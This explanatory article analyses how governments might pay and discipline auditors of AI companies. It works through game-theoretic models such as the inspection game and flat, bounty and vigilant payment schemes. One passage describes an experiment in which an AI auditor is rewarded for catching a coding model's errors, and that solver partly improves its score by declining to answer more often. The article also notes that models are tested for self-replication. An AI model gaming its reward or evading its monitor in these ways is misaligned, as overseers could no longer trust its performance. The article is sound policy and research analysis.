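# Incentive design for regulators overseeing AI developers

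## Why the overseer's own payoff matters

Incentive design for regulators overseeing AI developers is the study of how governments should pay, fund and discipline the bodies that check AI companies. These overseers may be public agencies, licensed private regulators or auditing firms. The subject draws on economics, game theory (the mathematics of situations in which each party's best choice depends on what the others choose) and the experience of older industries, where inspectors have long had their own reasons to inspect thoroughly or overlook problems.

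In the basic setting, a government sets the rules, overseers check whether companies follow them, and developers (the companies that build AI systems) choose between safe work and unsafe work, which skips precautions to reach the market sooner. California wrote a version of this arrangement into law on September 9, 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405. The bills set up a state register of AI auditors and an official credential for some of them, though no developer has to hire one, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, argued that the state cannot expect industry to "simply grade its own homework", as CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* reported. That is a good reason to bring in outside auditors,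 but it doesn't establish that they will actually check the developers' work.

### What each party wants and what it can see

A government wants AI systems that are safe and that people trust enough to use, and it would rather not delay harmless ones. It sees little of the work itself and relies mostly on audit reports, certificates and, later, news of accidents.

Developers want to be first with a product and to make money from it, but they also have some reason to make it safe even without oversight. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models businesses that build on another company's AI model and bear costs when it misbehaves. The model's provider can charge these businesses more for a safer product. Audits and fines increase spending on safety further, but they also reduce the profits from adopting AI and may slow adoption. This gives developers some reason to dislike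 anyone who pushes them to do more on safety.

An overseer wants income, net of its costs. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a principal-agent problem, in which a government (the principal) gives a job to somebody else (the agent) who has separate goals. Even an overseer that isn't corrupt can fail the public simply by saving money. Regulatory capture, in which an overseer comes to serve the firms it oversees, is a further danger.

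An overseer cannot directly observe whether a developer is safe, and the government cannot observe how hard the overseer looked for problems. When an overseer reports no problems, the government therefore cannot tell whether there were none to find or the overseer did not look.

Most outside assessments of AI developers rely on public information and publicly accessible products, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026). When developers do grant more access, they can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the assessment. The paper proposes four levels of assurance. At the lower levels the auditor relies heavily on what the company supplies, and only at the highest could an auditor rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues judged in January 2026 that the top two levels were not yet technically or organisationally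 feasible, so even a conscientious overseer has a blind spot and works partly on trust. To address the government's blind spot, they recommend an "auditor of auditors", which could revoke an auditor's accreditation. This body would need some way to tell good auditors from bad ones.

### High-quality and low-quality overseers

A high-quality overseer pays for the tools and staff needed to find unsafe behaviour. For example, in 2023 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested early versions of GPT-4 and Claude for the ability to copy themselves and carry on independently. A low-quality overseer does not make that investment. It might be an auditor who confirms that a company has a safety policy on file but never tests the model. The detection rate is the chance that an overseer finds unsafe behaviour when it is there. An auditor who would find a model's concealed ability to help with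 cyberattacks in six audits out of ten has a detection rate of 0.6 for that fault.

Detection means finding hidden unsafe behaviour by costly search, as when an auditor spends weeks probing a model for a weakness that the developer's tests missed. Disclosure means revealing unsafe behaviour one already knows about, as when an engineer reports a failed safety test that managers left out of a public document. A 2025 California law, SB 53, protects whistleblowers who report serious risks, as CBS News noted. That protection encourages disclosure but does not pay for detection.

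Bova et al. (2024), in *Both eyes open*, give the most direct model of an overseer's choice between high and low quality. They set the net profit of a low-quality overseer at 0 and that of a high-quality one at −1, because high quality requires expensive staff and equipment and because they expect developers to pay more to auditors who will judge them kindly. If the government pays every overseer a flat amount g for each company it checks, the high-quality overseer earns g − 1 and the low-quality one earns g. The gap remains 1 however large g becomes, so a flat payment may draw people into auditing but gives them no incentive to do it well.

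Heavier fines on developers don't close the gap either. In the basic model of Alalawi and colleagues, the payoff from enforcing the rules, minus the payoff from not bothering, comes to

−c − x(1 − y)v

where c is the cost of being able to enforce, x the share of users who adopt the system, y the share of developers who comply, and v what it costs the overseer to punish an offender. Every term is zero or negative, so enforcement never pays. The size of the developer's fine does not occur in the expression at all, because the fine falls on the developer and none of it reaches the overseer.

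The last type of actor is the conditional developer, which is safe only when it sees that its overseer is high-quality. An example would be an AI company that runs its full safety tests before a release only when the auditor has the staff to repeat them. Bova et al. assume that developers observe the overseer's quality before choosing how to behave, while the government cannot tell good overseers from bad. The first assumption is plausible, since a developer knows how many people the overseer sent, what access they wanted and which tests they ran. The second is more doubtful, and Bova et al. concede that where good evaluation is very expensive, a government might be able to tell in advance which overseers have paid for it.

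### Equilibrium

The models use two tools to work out where such a situation ends up. The older is the Nash equilibrium, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) defines as a set of strategies that are mutual best responses, meaning that nobody gains by changing strategy alone.

The example in the table has two competing developers and uses the values from Bova et al.'s main illustrations. The market is worth 100 per unit of time at safe speed. Precautions cost 1, and skipping them makes a developer 1.5 times as fast but carries a 60% risk of a disaster that wipes out its gain. A low-quality overseer catches nobody, while a high-quality one catches an unsafe developer 60% of the time and slows it to half the safe speed.

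| Overseer | Developer's choice | Payoff if the rival is safe | Payoff if the rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-quality | Safe | 49 | −1 |
| Low-quality | Unsafe | 60 | 30 |
| High-quality | Safe | 49 | 39 |
| High-quality | Unsafe | 44 | 25 at most |

Under the low-quality overseer, two safe developers have even chances of winning, so each expects 50 minus the 1 that precautions cost, or 49. If one of them drops its precautions, it wins for certain and sooner, and expects 100 × 1.5 × 0.4, or 60. The other then expects −1 and does better by dropping its precautions too. Each ends up expecting 30, and neither can improve on that alone, though both would have preferred 49. Bova et al. call conditions like these the dilemma zone, where society would prefer developers to be safe but competition makes them unsafe.

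With a high-quality overseer, a developer that breaks ranks escapes detection four times in ten, which adds 24 to its expected payoff. It gets caught six times in ten, and the slowdown then leaves it a one-in-three chance of winning, which adds 20. The total of 44 is less than the 49 it had. Being safe is now the better choice whatever the rival does, so the equilibrium moves from both unsafe to both safe. The developers are the same in the upper and lower halves of the table. The equilibrium changed because the overseer decided to spend money, which it had no reason to do on the profits given above.

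### Learning by copying

Equilibrium reasoning assumes that people can calculate all this. Evolutionary game theory, the other tool, assumes less. Players look at how their peers are doing and copy the successful ones. The theory began in biology, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the "evolution" can also be cultural, a change in habits and norms over time.

In the models of AI oversight this works as follows. Somebody picked at random looks at a random peer in the same population (overseers look at overseers, developers at developers) and adopts the peer's strategy with probability

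1 / (1 + exp(−β × payoff difference))

where the payoff difference is the peer's payoff minus one's own, and β sets how strongly success attracts imitators. The formula comes from statistical physics, and *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation* adapted it so that a single number could cover everything from random drift to strict imitation. If the two payoffs are equal, or if β is zero, the probability is one half. If β times the difference is 2.2, it is about 90%. A player sometimes copies a peer who is doing worse, which seems realistic enough.

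Copying alone cannot introduce a strategy that nobody is using, so the models add experiments in which one player switches strategy at random. These are rare enough that each one dies out or spreads to the whole population before the next one starts. In a population of 50, a new strategy with no advantage takes over with a probability of 1 in 50. If it has a small constant advantage, so that β times the payoff difference is 0.1 and each comparison favours it by 52.5 to 47.5, the probability rises to nearly 1 in 10. With a disadvantage of the same size, the probability drops below 1 in 1,000. A modest gap in overseers' profits can therefore decide what most overseers do, because slight biases add up over many comparisons.

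Between experiments, all overseers behave alike and all developers behave alike. Bova et al. have two strategies for overseers (high or low quality) and three for developers (always safe, always unsafe, conditional), which makes six possible states. The takeover probabilities determine how often the system moves from each state to every other, and those rates determine the stationary distribution, which is the share of time the system spends in each state over the long run. For example, if a system with only two states has a 1% chance per period of leaving state A and a 3% chance of leaving state B, it spends three quarters of its time in A.

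The models can show which way a payment rule shifts behavior and how, including who copies whom and at which point the good state breaks down. They cannot predict how often something will actually happen, so "Overseers are high-quality 70% of the time" is not a forecast, though it sounds like one. The inputs are assumptions, and nobody has measured the risk of disaster or the speed advantage in the table above.

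The structure of the models is also open to question. Bova et al. assume 50 developers. Rewarding overseers does less good when they cut the number to 10, which matters because a small number of companies build the most advanced AI. They also grant that large firms may plan ahead more than they imitate. As a partial check, they solve the same game for fully rational players, and where both methods give the same answer, it depends less on how companies learn. In *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026) criticize existing models for mostly assuming a winner-takes-all race and neglecting the social setting, including how users react. They also find few attempts to quantify the effects of proposed regulations. *Trust or Check?* (2026) criticizes earlier models more specifically for treating trust as a single decision to adopt a product. It finds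 that when users can keep checking a system over time, the cost of checking is a key influence on whether developers stay safe.

### Three questions for any design

Direction is still a great deal to know about a payment rule before a government adopts it. Three questions bring it out.

1. What does the overseer earn if all developers are safe? Good oversight may itself produce this state, by deterrence, and the overseer then has no catches to show for its money.
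2. What does the overseer earn if it misses something? If a miss costs nothing, then tools that prevent misses are pure expense.
3. What does the overseer earn if developers adapt to it?

Under a flat payment, the overseer's payoff is always g minus whatever it chose to spend on monitoring. An adversarial incentive pays the overseer only, or mainly, for catching unsafe behaviour, while a vigilant incentive pays it unless it is proven to have missed some. The payoffs under these two incentives differ from the flat-payment payoff and from each other.

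Adaptation is the hardest of the three to plan for. A conditional developer behaves safely only when the overseer is high-quality. A high-quality overseer therefore pays for a search that finds nothing, while a low-quality overseer saves that money and also finds nothing, even though the developer is unsafe. The two overseers' records are identical until there is an accident.

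## The inspection game: when rewarding inspectors lowers violations and when it raises them

A flat payment gives an overseer no reason to look for unsafe behaviour, so the obvious remedy is to pay for what it finds. The standard model of this remedy is the inspection game, in which a firm decides whether to break a rule and an inspector decides whether to check. A bigger reward for catching violations can lower or raise the number of violations, depending on what the firm knows about the inspector when it decides.

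Suppose an AI developer gains 10 by skipping its safety tests before a release. An inspector can check the release at a cost of 1. If the developer skipped the tests, a check detects this with probability 0.5. The developer then pays a fine of 40, and the government pays the inspector a bounty, which starts at 4. Any violation also reduces the inspector's payoff by 3 because the inspector is blamed for it.

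These numbers depend on several assumptions. A check exposes a violation but doesn't prevent the harm, so the inspector is blamed whether or not they catch the firm. A firm that is caught pays the fine but keeps its gain of 10. Inspectors never accuse an innocent firm, and both sides care only about their average payoff.

| | Inspector checks | Inspector doesn't check |
|---|---|---|
| Firm violates | Firm −10, inspector −2 | Firm 10, inspector −3 |
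| Firm complies | Firm 0, inspector −1 | Firm 0, inspector 0 |

### When both sides move at once

No cell in this table is stable. If the inspector checks, the firm does better to comply. But if the firm complies, checking wastes money, so the inspector stops and the firm violates again. The only Nash equilibrium is mixed, meaning that each side chooses at random, with odds set so that the other can't gain by changing its strategy.

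The inspector is indifferent when the expected bounty from a check equals its cost. The blame drops out, because it is the same either way:

violation rate × detection rate × bounty = inspection cost

violation rate = inspection cost / (detection rate × bounty)

With a bounty of 4, the violation rate is 1 / (0.5 × 4), or 50%. With a bounty of 20 it is 1 / (0.5 × 20), or 10%. So in this version a bounty works, and a larger one works better. (It has to exceed 2, or a check would lose money even against a certain offender.)

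The firm is indifferent when the expected fine equals the gain:

inspection rate = gain / (detection rate × fine)

The inspection rate is 10 / (0.5 × 40), or 50%. Doubling the fine to 80 halves the inspection rate to 25% but doesn't change the violation rate, which depends only on the inspector's payoffs.

*The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis* (Tsebelis, 1989) made this result famous with the example of speeding drivers and police. A higher fine may well reduce speeding at first, but the police then notice that there is less to catch and cut their patrols, and drivers speed up again until the old violation rate returns. Rewards for good behaviour fail in the same way. If a government paid the developer 5 for complying, an inspection rate of 25% would be enough to keep it indifferent between complying and violating, and it would still violate half the time. The paper also applied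 the argument to regulated industries and concluded that policymakers should reduce violations by changing the monitors' payoffs. *Penalty has no Impact on Crime* (Tsebelis, 1990) repeated this conclusion.

### Replies to Tsebelis

Taken literally, the claim about fines is too strong even within the game. If the fine in the example fell below 20, the firm would profit from violating even under constant inspection, so it would always violate. Hirshleifer and Rasmusen (1992), in *Are Equilibrium Strategies Unaffected by Incentives?*, argued that when both sides move at once, fines are irrelevant only if the changes in payoffs are small enough and the available policies are discrete (inspect or don't) rather than on a sliding scale.

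In *Crime and Punishment* (Bianco, Ordeshook and Tsebelis 1990), Bianco wanted a repeated game and Ordeshook wanted more than two players, while Tsebelis defended his original analysis. Another paper called *Crime and Punishment* (Weissing and Ostrom 1991) concluded that Tsebelis's result holds in some games and fails in others, depending on how a player is linked to others in a similar position. AI developers are closely linked, since what one gains by skipping tests depends on whether its rivals skip theirs. That seems a good reason to check whether Tsebelis's result applies to them before relying on it.

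Evidence that people behave this way is mixed. Tsebelis cited a 1978 review for the US National Academy of Sciences, which found too little evidence to confirm that penalties deter crime. But a lack of good evidence for an effect is weak support for a theory that predicts none. In *Does Punishment Matter?*, Pradiptyo (2007) rebuilt the payoffs from empirical studies and found that the severity of punishment may affect offending. Laboratory experiments reviewed in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) partly support Tsebelis. Higher penalties reduce inspection, as he predicted, but offenders respond to penalties more than the equilibrium predicts.

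Penalties can also regain their effect on crime when the population is small. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025) models citizens and inspectors who copy more successful peers, much as in the evolutionary models of AI oversight. In an infinite population, crime and inspection cycle endlessly around the mixed equilibrium. In a finite one, chance eventually eliminates one strategy on each side. Crime is more likely to disappear when penalties are high or, surprisingly, barely above the gain from crime, and least likely to disappear when they are in between.

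Ishikawa and Fontanari also looked at the case where inspectors are very rare compared with citizens. The penalty again stops mattering, and the outcome depends on the initial crime rate. If that rate is below equilibrium, inspectors find too little crime to cover their costs and all give up before the rate has changed much. Eventually every citizen commits crime. This is a warning about early success, but it assumes that nobody ever retries an abandoned strategy, whereas a real government could send inspectors back after the first scandal.

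### When the firm sees the inspector first

So far, the case for bounties holds. But in 2004 Luciano Andreozzi showed that rewarding inspectors can increase crime if the inspector commits to an inspection rate and the firm observes it before acting. Agarwal and colleagues mention this among the counterintuitive results in their review.

In the example, the firm compares its gain of 10 with an expected fine equal to 20 times the inspection rate. It complies if the rate is at least 50% (assuming it complies when indifferent) and violates otherwise. The inspector therefore has two options worth considering.

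The inspector can inspect with 50% probability. Nobody then violates, so the inspector receives no blame and no bounties. Its payoff is −0.5, the expected cost of its inspections, whatever the size of the bounty.

Or it can inspect at just under 50%. The firm now always violates, and the inspector catches it almost a quarter of the time. Its payoff approaches

0.5 × (0.5 × bounty − 1) − 3 = 0.25 × bounty − 3.5

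If the firm violates, the inspector's expected payoff is 0.25 × bounty − 3.5, compared with −0.5 if the firm is deterred. The two are equal at a bounty of 12. The inspector therefore prefers to deter when the bounty is 4, since a violation would yield −2.5, but prefers violations when the bounty is 20 and the payoff rises to 1.5. Above 12, the inspector does best by inspecting slightly too little to deter the firm. At an inspection rate of 49%, for example, the firm still expects to gain 0.2 by violating, and an inspector with a bounty of 20 expects to earn 1.41 instead of losing 0.5.

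Raising the bounty from 4 to 20 cuts violations from 50% to 10% in the first version but raises them from zero to 100% in this one. With no bounty, the inspector would still have deterred the firm, because avoiding 3 in blame is worth 0.5 in inspection costs. Without the blame, the inspector would not deter the firm at any bounty.

In general, the inspector prefers violations once

bounty > blame × fine / gain

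The fine also affects the bounty at which the inspector stops wanting to deter violations. Doubling the fine to 80 raises this threshold from 12 to 24, because deterrence then takes less inspection, and an inspector who stays just below the deterrent rate catches fewer violations. If the firm instead gains 20 from a violation rather than 10, the threshold drops from 12 to 6, which is worrying because the gains from being first in the AI industry may be very large. Better detection tools reduce the inspection needed for deterrence but don't change the threshold, because the detection rate cancels out.

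The numbers also depend on the assumption that inspection doesn't prevent harm. In *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013), the inspector suffers a loss only when the offender escapes. That would suit an audit before release, where a catch can keep a dangerous model off the market. If a catch spares the inspector the blame in the example, the violation rates under simultaneous moves fall to about 29% and 9%. But when the firm observes the inspector, the threshold also falls, from 12 to 9, because each catch is now worth the bounty plus 3 in avoided blame, although at least some of the violations then do no harm.

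An inspector that exploits this could look excellent to outsiders, because it would report catching violations in nearly a quarter of the releases. One that deterred everybody would have nothing to report unless the government planted violations for it to find.

### Who can commit, and who can watch

Tsebelis claimed that the original result survives when one side moves first. He argued that police who patrol enough to stop all speeding will then want to patrol less, so this cannot last. Hirshleifer and Rasmusen replied that incentives do change behaviour when the policy-maker moves first. The disagreement is about whether the first mover can commit to its choice. In the example, an inspector facing a fully compliant firm could save 0.5 by not inspecting. If it can do so unnoticed, the firm will anticipate this, and the game is back to simultaneous moves. If its inspection rate is fixed or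 any reduction is visible, deterrence can hold.

Inspectors benefit from being able to commit to a strategy in advance. In the example, commitment raises the inspector's payoff from −1.5 to −0.5 with a bounty of 4, and from −0.3 to 1.5 with a bounty of 20. The public also benefits when the bounty is 4, but not when it is 20. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) shows that commitment also raises the inspector's payoff in a game where the inspector spreads a limited number of visits over a longer period while the other side counts them.

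AI oversight looks closer to the observed version. As in the model with conditional developers, a developer can see its auditor's staff, access and methods, which change slowly. Surprise visits make little difference, because the developer needs to know only how often checks happen and how good they are, not when the next one is due.

Effort is harder to see than capacity, since an auditor may have twenty engineers on the contract and let them skim the logs. Perhaps the most realistic version is therefore one in which the developer sees the auditor's capacity but not how much of it the auditor uses. Suppose capacity costs nothing until the auditor uses it. An auditor with enough capacity to deter violations ends up in the simultaneous game, while one with slightly too little faces constant violations and checks as often as it can. With a bounty of 4, the auditor gets −1.5 if it has enough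 capacity and −2.5 if it has slightly too little, so it builds enough. With a bounty of 20, it gets −0.3 and 1.5 respectively, so it chooses to have too little. The auditor's choice again switches at a bounty of exactly 12.

| Bounty | Violations if the firm sees nothing | Violations if it sees the inspection rate | Violations if it sees only capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 4 | 50% | 0% | 50% |
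| 11 | 18% | 0% | 18% |
| 13 | 15% | 100% | 100% |
| 20 | 10% | 100% | 100% |

In the last column, a moderate bounty is better than none, and the best one is just below the point of collapse. Aiming for that point is risky, because a government would have to know the blame, the fine and the developer's gain to find it. Capacity surely costs money to maintain, so a bounty can also be too small. Suppose enough capacity to deter violations costs 2 to maintain. With a bounty of 4, an auditor that builds it ends up with −3.5, while one with no capacity ends up with −3, the blame for constant violations. Only a bounty above 6 makes the capacity worth building. The collapse still comes at a bounty of 12, because slightly too little capacity to deter costs almost as much to maintain as enough.

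### An AI auditor paid to catch an AI solver

Both players can also be AI models. Agarwal and colleagues trained one language model (the solver) to write code and another (the auditor) to write tests that would expose its mistakes. Either could also abstain. Their theoretical model is the simultaneous game with one addition, a penalty for the auditor when it challenges a correct answer. The share of bad answers at equilibrium is then

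(audit cost + false-alarm penalty) / (catch reward + false-alarm penalty)

With an audit cost of 1, a catch reward of 10 and no false-alarm penalty, the equilibrium violation rate is 10%, as in the basic game with perfect detection. A false-alarm penalty of 5 raises it to 40%, because the auditor becomes more reluctant to check.

Learning models don't necessarily settle at such an equilibrium, so Agarwal and colleagues used an algorithm to choose among eight reward schemes during training, based on how well the pair had been doing. Wrong answers fell from 62% to 29% of all attempts and abstentions, while two fixed schemes left them at about 60%. On a separate set of 400 programming problems, the solver gave wrong answers 57% of the time, compared with 84% under the simpler fixed scheme.

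Part of that improvement came from the solver declining to answer more often. On the separate problems, it solved fewer than the solver under the simpler fixed scheme. Each figure comes from a single training run. The experiment is decent evidence that the auditor's rewards are worth adjusting along with the solver's, but it doesn't test Andreozzi's problem, because the auditor never announced an inspection rate for the solver to observe.

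## Pay for catches against pay withdrawn after a miss

The inspection game has only one firm, which gains a fixed amount by breaking the rule, whereas AI developers race each other. Bova et al. modeled such a race together with the overseer's choice between high and low quality, and used the model to compare adversarial and vigilant incentives. Their 2023 preprint is about private regulators and calls the payment for catches a "bounty incentive". The 2024 journal version uses the same model but is about auditors and calls the payment an "adversarial incentive".

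In this model, no adversarial incentive sustains good oversight in the dilemma zone, however large the payment. A vigilant incentive slightly larger than the extra cost of quality does, though with lapses.

### The race

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, had already modelled the race itself, in which two developers compete for a prize B that goes to whoever first brings a new AI capability to market. A safe developer needs W rounds of work and pays c per round for precautions. An unsafe developer takes no precautions and works s times as fast, so it finishes in W/s rounds, but with probability p_r it suffers a disaster that wipes out everything it has earned. If both finish together, they share the prize.

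Payoffs are averages per round, so a win at unsafe speed is worth sB/W instead of B/W. Let p be the chance of no disaster, or 1 − p_r. If the overseer never catches anybody, the payoffs are:

- B/2W − c for each of two safe developers
- psB/2W for each of two unsafe developers
- psB/W for an unsafe developer whose rival is safe, and −c for that rival

With B/W = 100, c = 1, s = 1.5 and a disaster risk of 0.6, these are the 49, 30, 60 and −1 of the earlier example. (Both versions of the paper leave s out of the payoff for an unsafe developer with a safe rival, which would make it 40. That looks like a slip, because this developer also finishes early, and the thresholds below follow only if s is included.)

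Han and colleagues also give developers a smaller benefit of 4 per round from products they sell during the race. Bova et al. leave this benefit out of their payoff table because the prize, worth 100 per round, is much larger. That is reasonable only for a short race. If the same prize took a million rounds to reach instead of 100, it would be worth 0.01 per round. Han and colleagues find that safe developers tend to do better in such long races, sometimes even where society would gain from more risk-taking. The case for paying overseers in this model therefore applies to a race that developers expect to finish soon.

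### Deriving the dilemma zone

"Society" in this model is just the developers' payoffs added together. It prefers safety when two safe developers earn more than two unsafe ones:

B/2W − c > psB/2W

The cost of precautions is tiny next to the prize. Without it, the condition becomes p < 1/s, or

p_r > 1 − 1/s

What developers actually do is a separate matter. When they learn by copying, they tend to end up with the risk-dominant strategy, which is the one that earns more on average against a rival who is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. Safety is risk-dominant when

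(B/2W − c) + (−c) > psB/W + psB/2W

Without the cost of precautions, this becomes p < 1/(3s), or

p_r > 1 − 1/(3s)

In the dilemma zone, between the two thresholds, the risk is high enough for society to prefer safety but too low to make developers choose it. With s = 1.5, the zone runs from a risk of 0.33 to 0.78. Below that range, developers and society both prefer speed. Above it, the danger to the developers themselves is enough to make them choose safety.

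Both versions of the paper print these inequalities the wrong way round, as p > 1/s and p > 1/(3s). In the example, a risk of 0.6 means that p is 0.4, which is below 1/s (0.67) and above 1/(3s) (0.22). The printed conditions would therefore imply that society prefers unsafe development while developers choose safety. But the example's payoffs show that each developer does best by skipping precautions, although both would earn more if both were safe. Han and colleagues state the conditions in terms of the risk, with the correct signs, and also place this example in the dilemma zone.

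In the part of the zone where risk is below about 0.67, skipping precautions earns a developer more whatever its rival does. Between 0.67 and 0.78, a developer does best by matching its rival. At a risk of 0.7, safety earns 49 against a safe rival, while skipping precautions earns 45. Against an unsafe rival, safety earns −1 and skipping precautions earns 22.5. A developer that considers its rival equally likely to be safe or unsafe therefore expects 24 from safety and about 34 from skipping precautions. In this range, a credible agreement between developers to take precautions might partly replace oversight.

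The calculation includes only harm to the developer that has the disaster. If the public also suffers, society should prefer safety even at some risks below 0.33, so the true dilemma zone is wider.

### What an overseer does to the race

An overseer finds an unsafe developer with probability d, the detection rate, and slows it to a fraction φ of the safe speed. Bova et al. mostly set φ at 0.5. They consider a complete ban (φ = 0) implausible because governments have rarely managed to keep powerful companies out of markets where they are established, citing Microsoft as an example.

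An unsafe developer with a safe rival then expects

p(1 − d)sB/W + d × φ/(1 + φ) × B/W

The first part is what the developer earns if it escapes detection, and the second is its reduced chance of winning if it is caught. The second part includes no risk of disaster, so the model assumes that a catch comes in time to prevent the harm. That assumption fits a test before release better than an investigation after an accident.

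A detection rate of 0.6 gives the 44 in the earlier example, which is low enough to deter unsafe behaviour. The overseer does not need a rate that high, since any rate above about 0.43 makes safety the better choice against both kinds of rival. An overseer who misses more than half of all unsafe behaviour can therefore still deter it, provided developers know the detection rate.

Han and colleagues' conditional strategy copied the rival's previous move, whereas Bova et al.'s conditional developer responds to the overseer. It therefore earns the same as an always-safe developer when overseers are high-quality, and the same as an always-unsafe developer when they are low-quality. Since players copy only on the basis of payoffs, a population of developers can drift between two strategies that currently earn the same, and this explains much of what happens under vigilant pay.

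### What the overseer earns

A flat payment of any size leaves a high-quality overseer earning 1 less than a low-quality one. The copying formula uses only the difference between two payoffs, so overseers move towards low quality as fast with a flat payment of 100 as with no payment.

An incentive payment has to depend on something the government can see. The government can see catches if it pays for them, because overseers then have every reason to report them. It can also see some misses, when a danger comes to light that an overseer should have found. The government can pay an amount g for a catch (an adversarial incentive), or pay g from the start and take it back after a miss (a vigilant incentive).

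The table shows what overseers earn per developer with Bova et al.'s values: a payment of 1.2 and detection rates of 0.6 for high quality and 0 for low quality.

| Payment | Overseer | Developers always safe | Developers always unsafe | Developers conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | High-quality | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Flat | Low-quality | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Adversarial | High-quality | −1 | −0.28 | −1 |
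| Adversarial | Low-quality | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Vigilant | High-quality | 0.2 | −0.57 | 0.2 |
| Vigilant | Low-quality | 1.2 | 0 | 0 |

Under adversarial pay, a high-quality overseer earns less after costs than a low-quality one in every column. Against developers that are always unsafe, the high-quality overseer collects 1.2 six times in ten, or 0.72 on average, which doesn't cover its extra cost of 1.

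Against developers that are always unsafe, high-quality oversight is profitable once the bounty exceeds 1/0.6, or about 1.67, and it earns 0.2 at a bounty of 2. A larger bounty doesn't help against conditional developers. They behave safely as soon as they see a high-quality overseer, so the overseer never catches them and earns −1 whatever the bounty.

A larger bounty can even make matters worse. Suppose a low-quality overseer catches unsafe behaviour one time in ten. With a bounty of 10, it earns an average of 1 from conditional developers, because they are unsafe in its presence. The high-quality overseer still earns −1, so the advantage of low quality doubles from 1 to 2. Andreozzi's result for the inspection game has the same cause, since in both cases an overseer that deters violations gives up the income from catching them.

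Vigilant pay treats conditional developers in the opposite way. A high-quality overseer makes them safe, has nothing to miss, and keeps its 1.2. A low-quality overseer lets them be unsafe, fails to catch them, and loses the payment. High quality now has the higher payoff, by 0.2. This calculation makes the strong assumption that the government discovers every miss.

Bova et al. multiply the payment by the square of the detection rate, so a high-quality overseer facing unsafe developers expects 1.2 × 0.6 × 0.6 − 1, or −0.57. They don't explain the square directly, but they remark that overseers go unpaid if they can neither deter unsafe developers nor "catch them all". Each race has two developers, so the chance of catching both is 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.36, and an overseer that misses one apparently loses its payment for both.

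If the government instead withdrew the payment separately for each miss, the high-quality overseer would earn −0.28, the same as under adversarial pay. The advantage of vigilant pay therefore comes from what an overseer earns when it has deterred a developer. For developers who are always unsafe, vigilant pay is no better than a bounty and, with the square, somewhat worse.

### The condition for high quality

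A forward-looking overseer would not take the developers' behaviour as given. It would work backwards from their responses. In the dilemma zone, with a good enough detection rate, high quality leads to safe developers and low quality leads to unsafe ones. The overseer compares only those two outcomes and chooses high quality if

r_h + (payment for high quality when developers are safe) > r_l + (payment for low quality when developers are unsafe)

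where r_h and r_l are the overseer's profits before the payment, here −1 and 0.

Adversarial pay, which rewards the overseer for catches, adds nothing to the left side of the inequality, because safe developers give the overseer nothing to catch. On the right side, it adds g times the low-quality detection rate, which is zero at best, so adversarial pay fails.

Vigilant pay contributes g on the left. On the right, the low-quality overseer keeps its payment only if it happens to catch both unsafe developers, which has a probability of p_l², where p_l is its detection rate. The condition becomes

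r_h + g > r_l + g × p_l²

g > (r_l − r_h) / (1 − p_l²)

With Bova et al.'s values, the payment must exceed 1, the difference in cost between high and low quality. They use 1.2 because a small margin makes overseers learn faster. If low-quality overseers were better and caught 30% of unsafe behaviour, the minimum would rise to 1.10. A payment of 1.2 is enough until their detection rate reaches about 41%. At that rate, low-quality overseers are almost good enough to deter developers from unsafe behaviour, so the government has less reason to pay for better ones.

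The high-quality detection rate doesn't appear in the condition. Once the overseer has deterred the developers, it has nothing left to detect, so its ability to detect affects its income only by making them safe. The government can therefore set the payment without measuring that ability, but it does need to know the difference in cost.

Bova et al. point out that other payments could also work, as long as the overseer's income rises with its detection rate or with the number of safe developers.

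### Which way behaviour moves

The condition above assumes forward-looking overseers. If overseers and developers copy their peers instead, the system moves among the six combinations of overseer quality and developer strategy. The next table shows where each combination leads at a payment of 1.2.

| Overseers | Developers | Under adversarial pay | Under vigilant pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-quality | Always safe | Overseers drop quality (0 beats −1) | Overseers drop quality (1.2 beats 0.2) |
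| High-quality | Always unsafe | Overseers drop quality (0 beats −0.28) or developers become safe | Overseers drop quality (0 beats −0.57) or developers become safe |
| High-quality | Conditional | Overseers drop quality (0 beats −1) | Nobody gains by changing, but developers can drift to always safe |
| Low-quality | Always safe | Developers become unsafe or conditional | Developers become unsafe or conditional |
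| Low-quality | Always unsafe | Nobody gains by changing, but developers can drift to conditional | Nobody gains by changing, but developers can drift to conditional |
| Low-quality | Conditional | Nobody gains by changing, but developers can drift to always unsafe | Overseers raise quality (0.2 beats 0) |

Vigilant pay reverses only the movement between high and low quality when developers are conditional. The other movements go in the same direction under both payments.

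The payoffs also give a rough estimate of how long the system spends in each state. The percentages below assume 50 overseers and 50 developers, and use Bova et al.'s imitation strength of 0.02 for developers. Overseers' payoffs are much smaller, so the calculation makes overseers more sensitive to differences in payoff, with a 90% chance of copying a peer whose payoff is 1 higher.

### Under adversarial pay

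When good overseers first enter a market full of unsafe developers, they catch many of them but still lose 0.28 per developer, so some give up. Meanwhile, a developer that tries being safe does better than its rivals and may attract imitators. Safe behaviour spreads from a single such developer to the whole market more than one time in five.

If it does, the overseers stop earning anything from catches. They now lose 1 per developer, while an overseer that fires its testing staff loses nothing, so soon they all fire theirs. If the developers have become always safe, they stay safe for a while with nobody competent checking them. Then one developer skips its tests, earns 60 instead of 49, and the others follow. If the developers have become conditional, they turn unsafe as soon as the overseers cut back.

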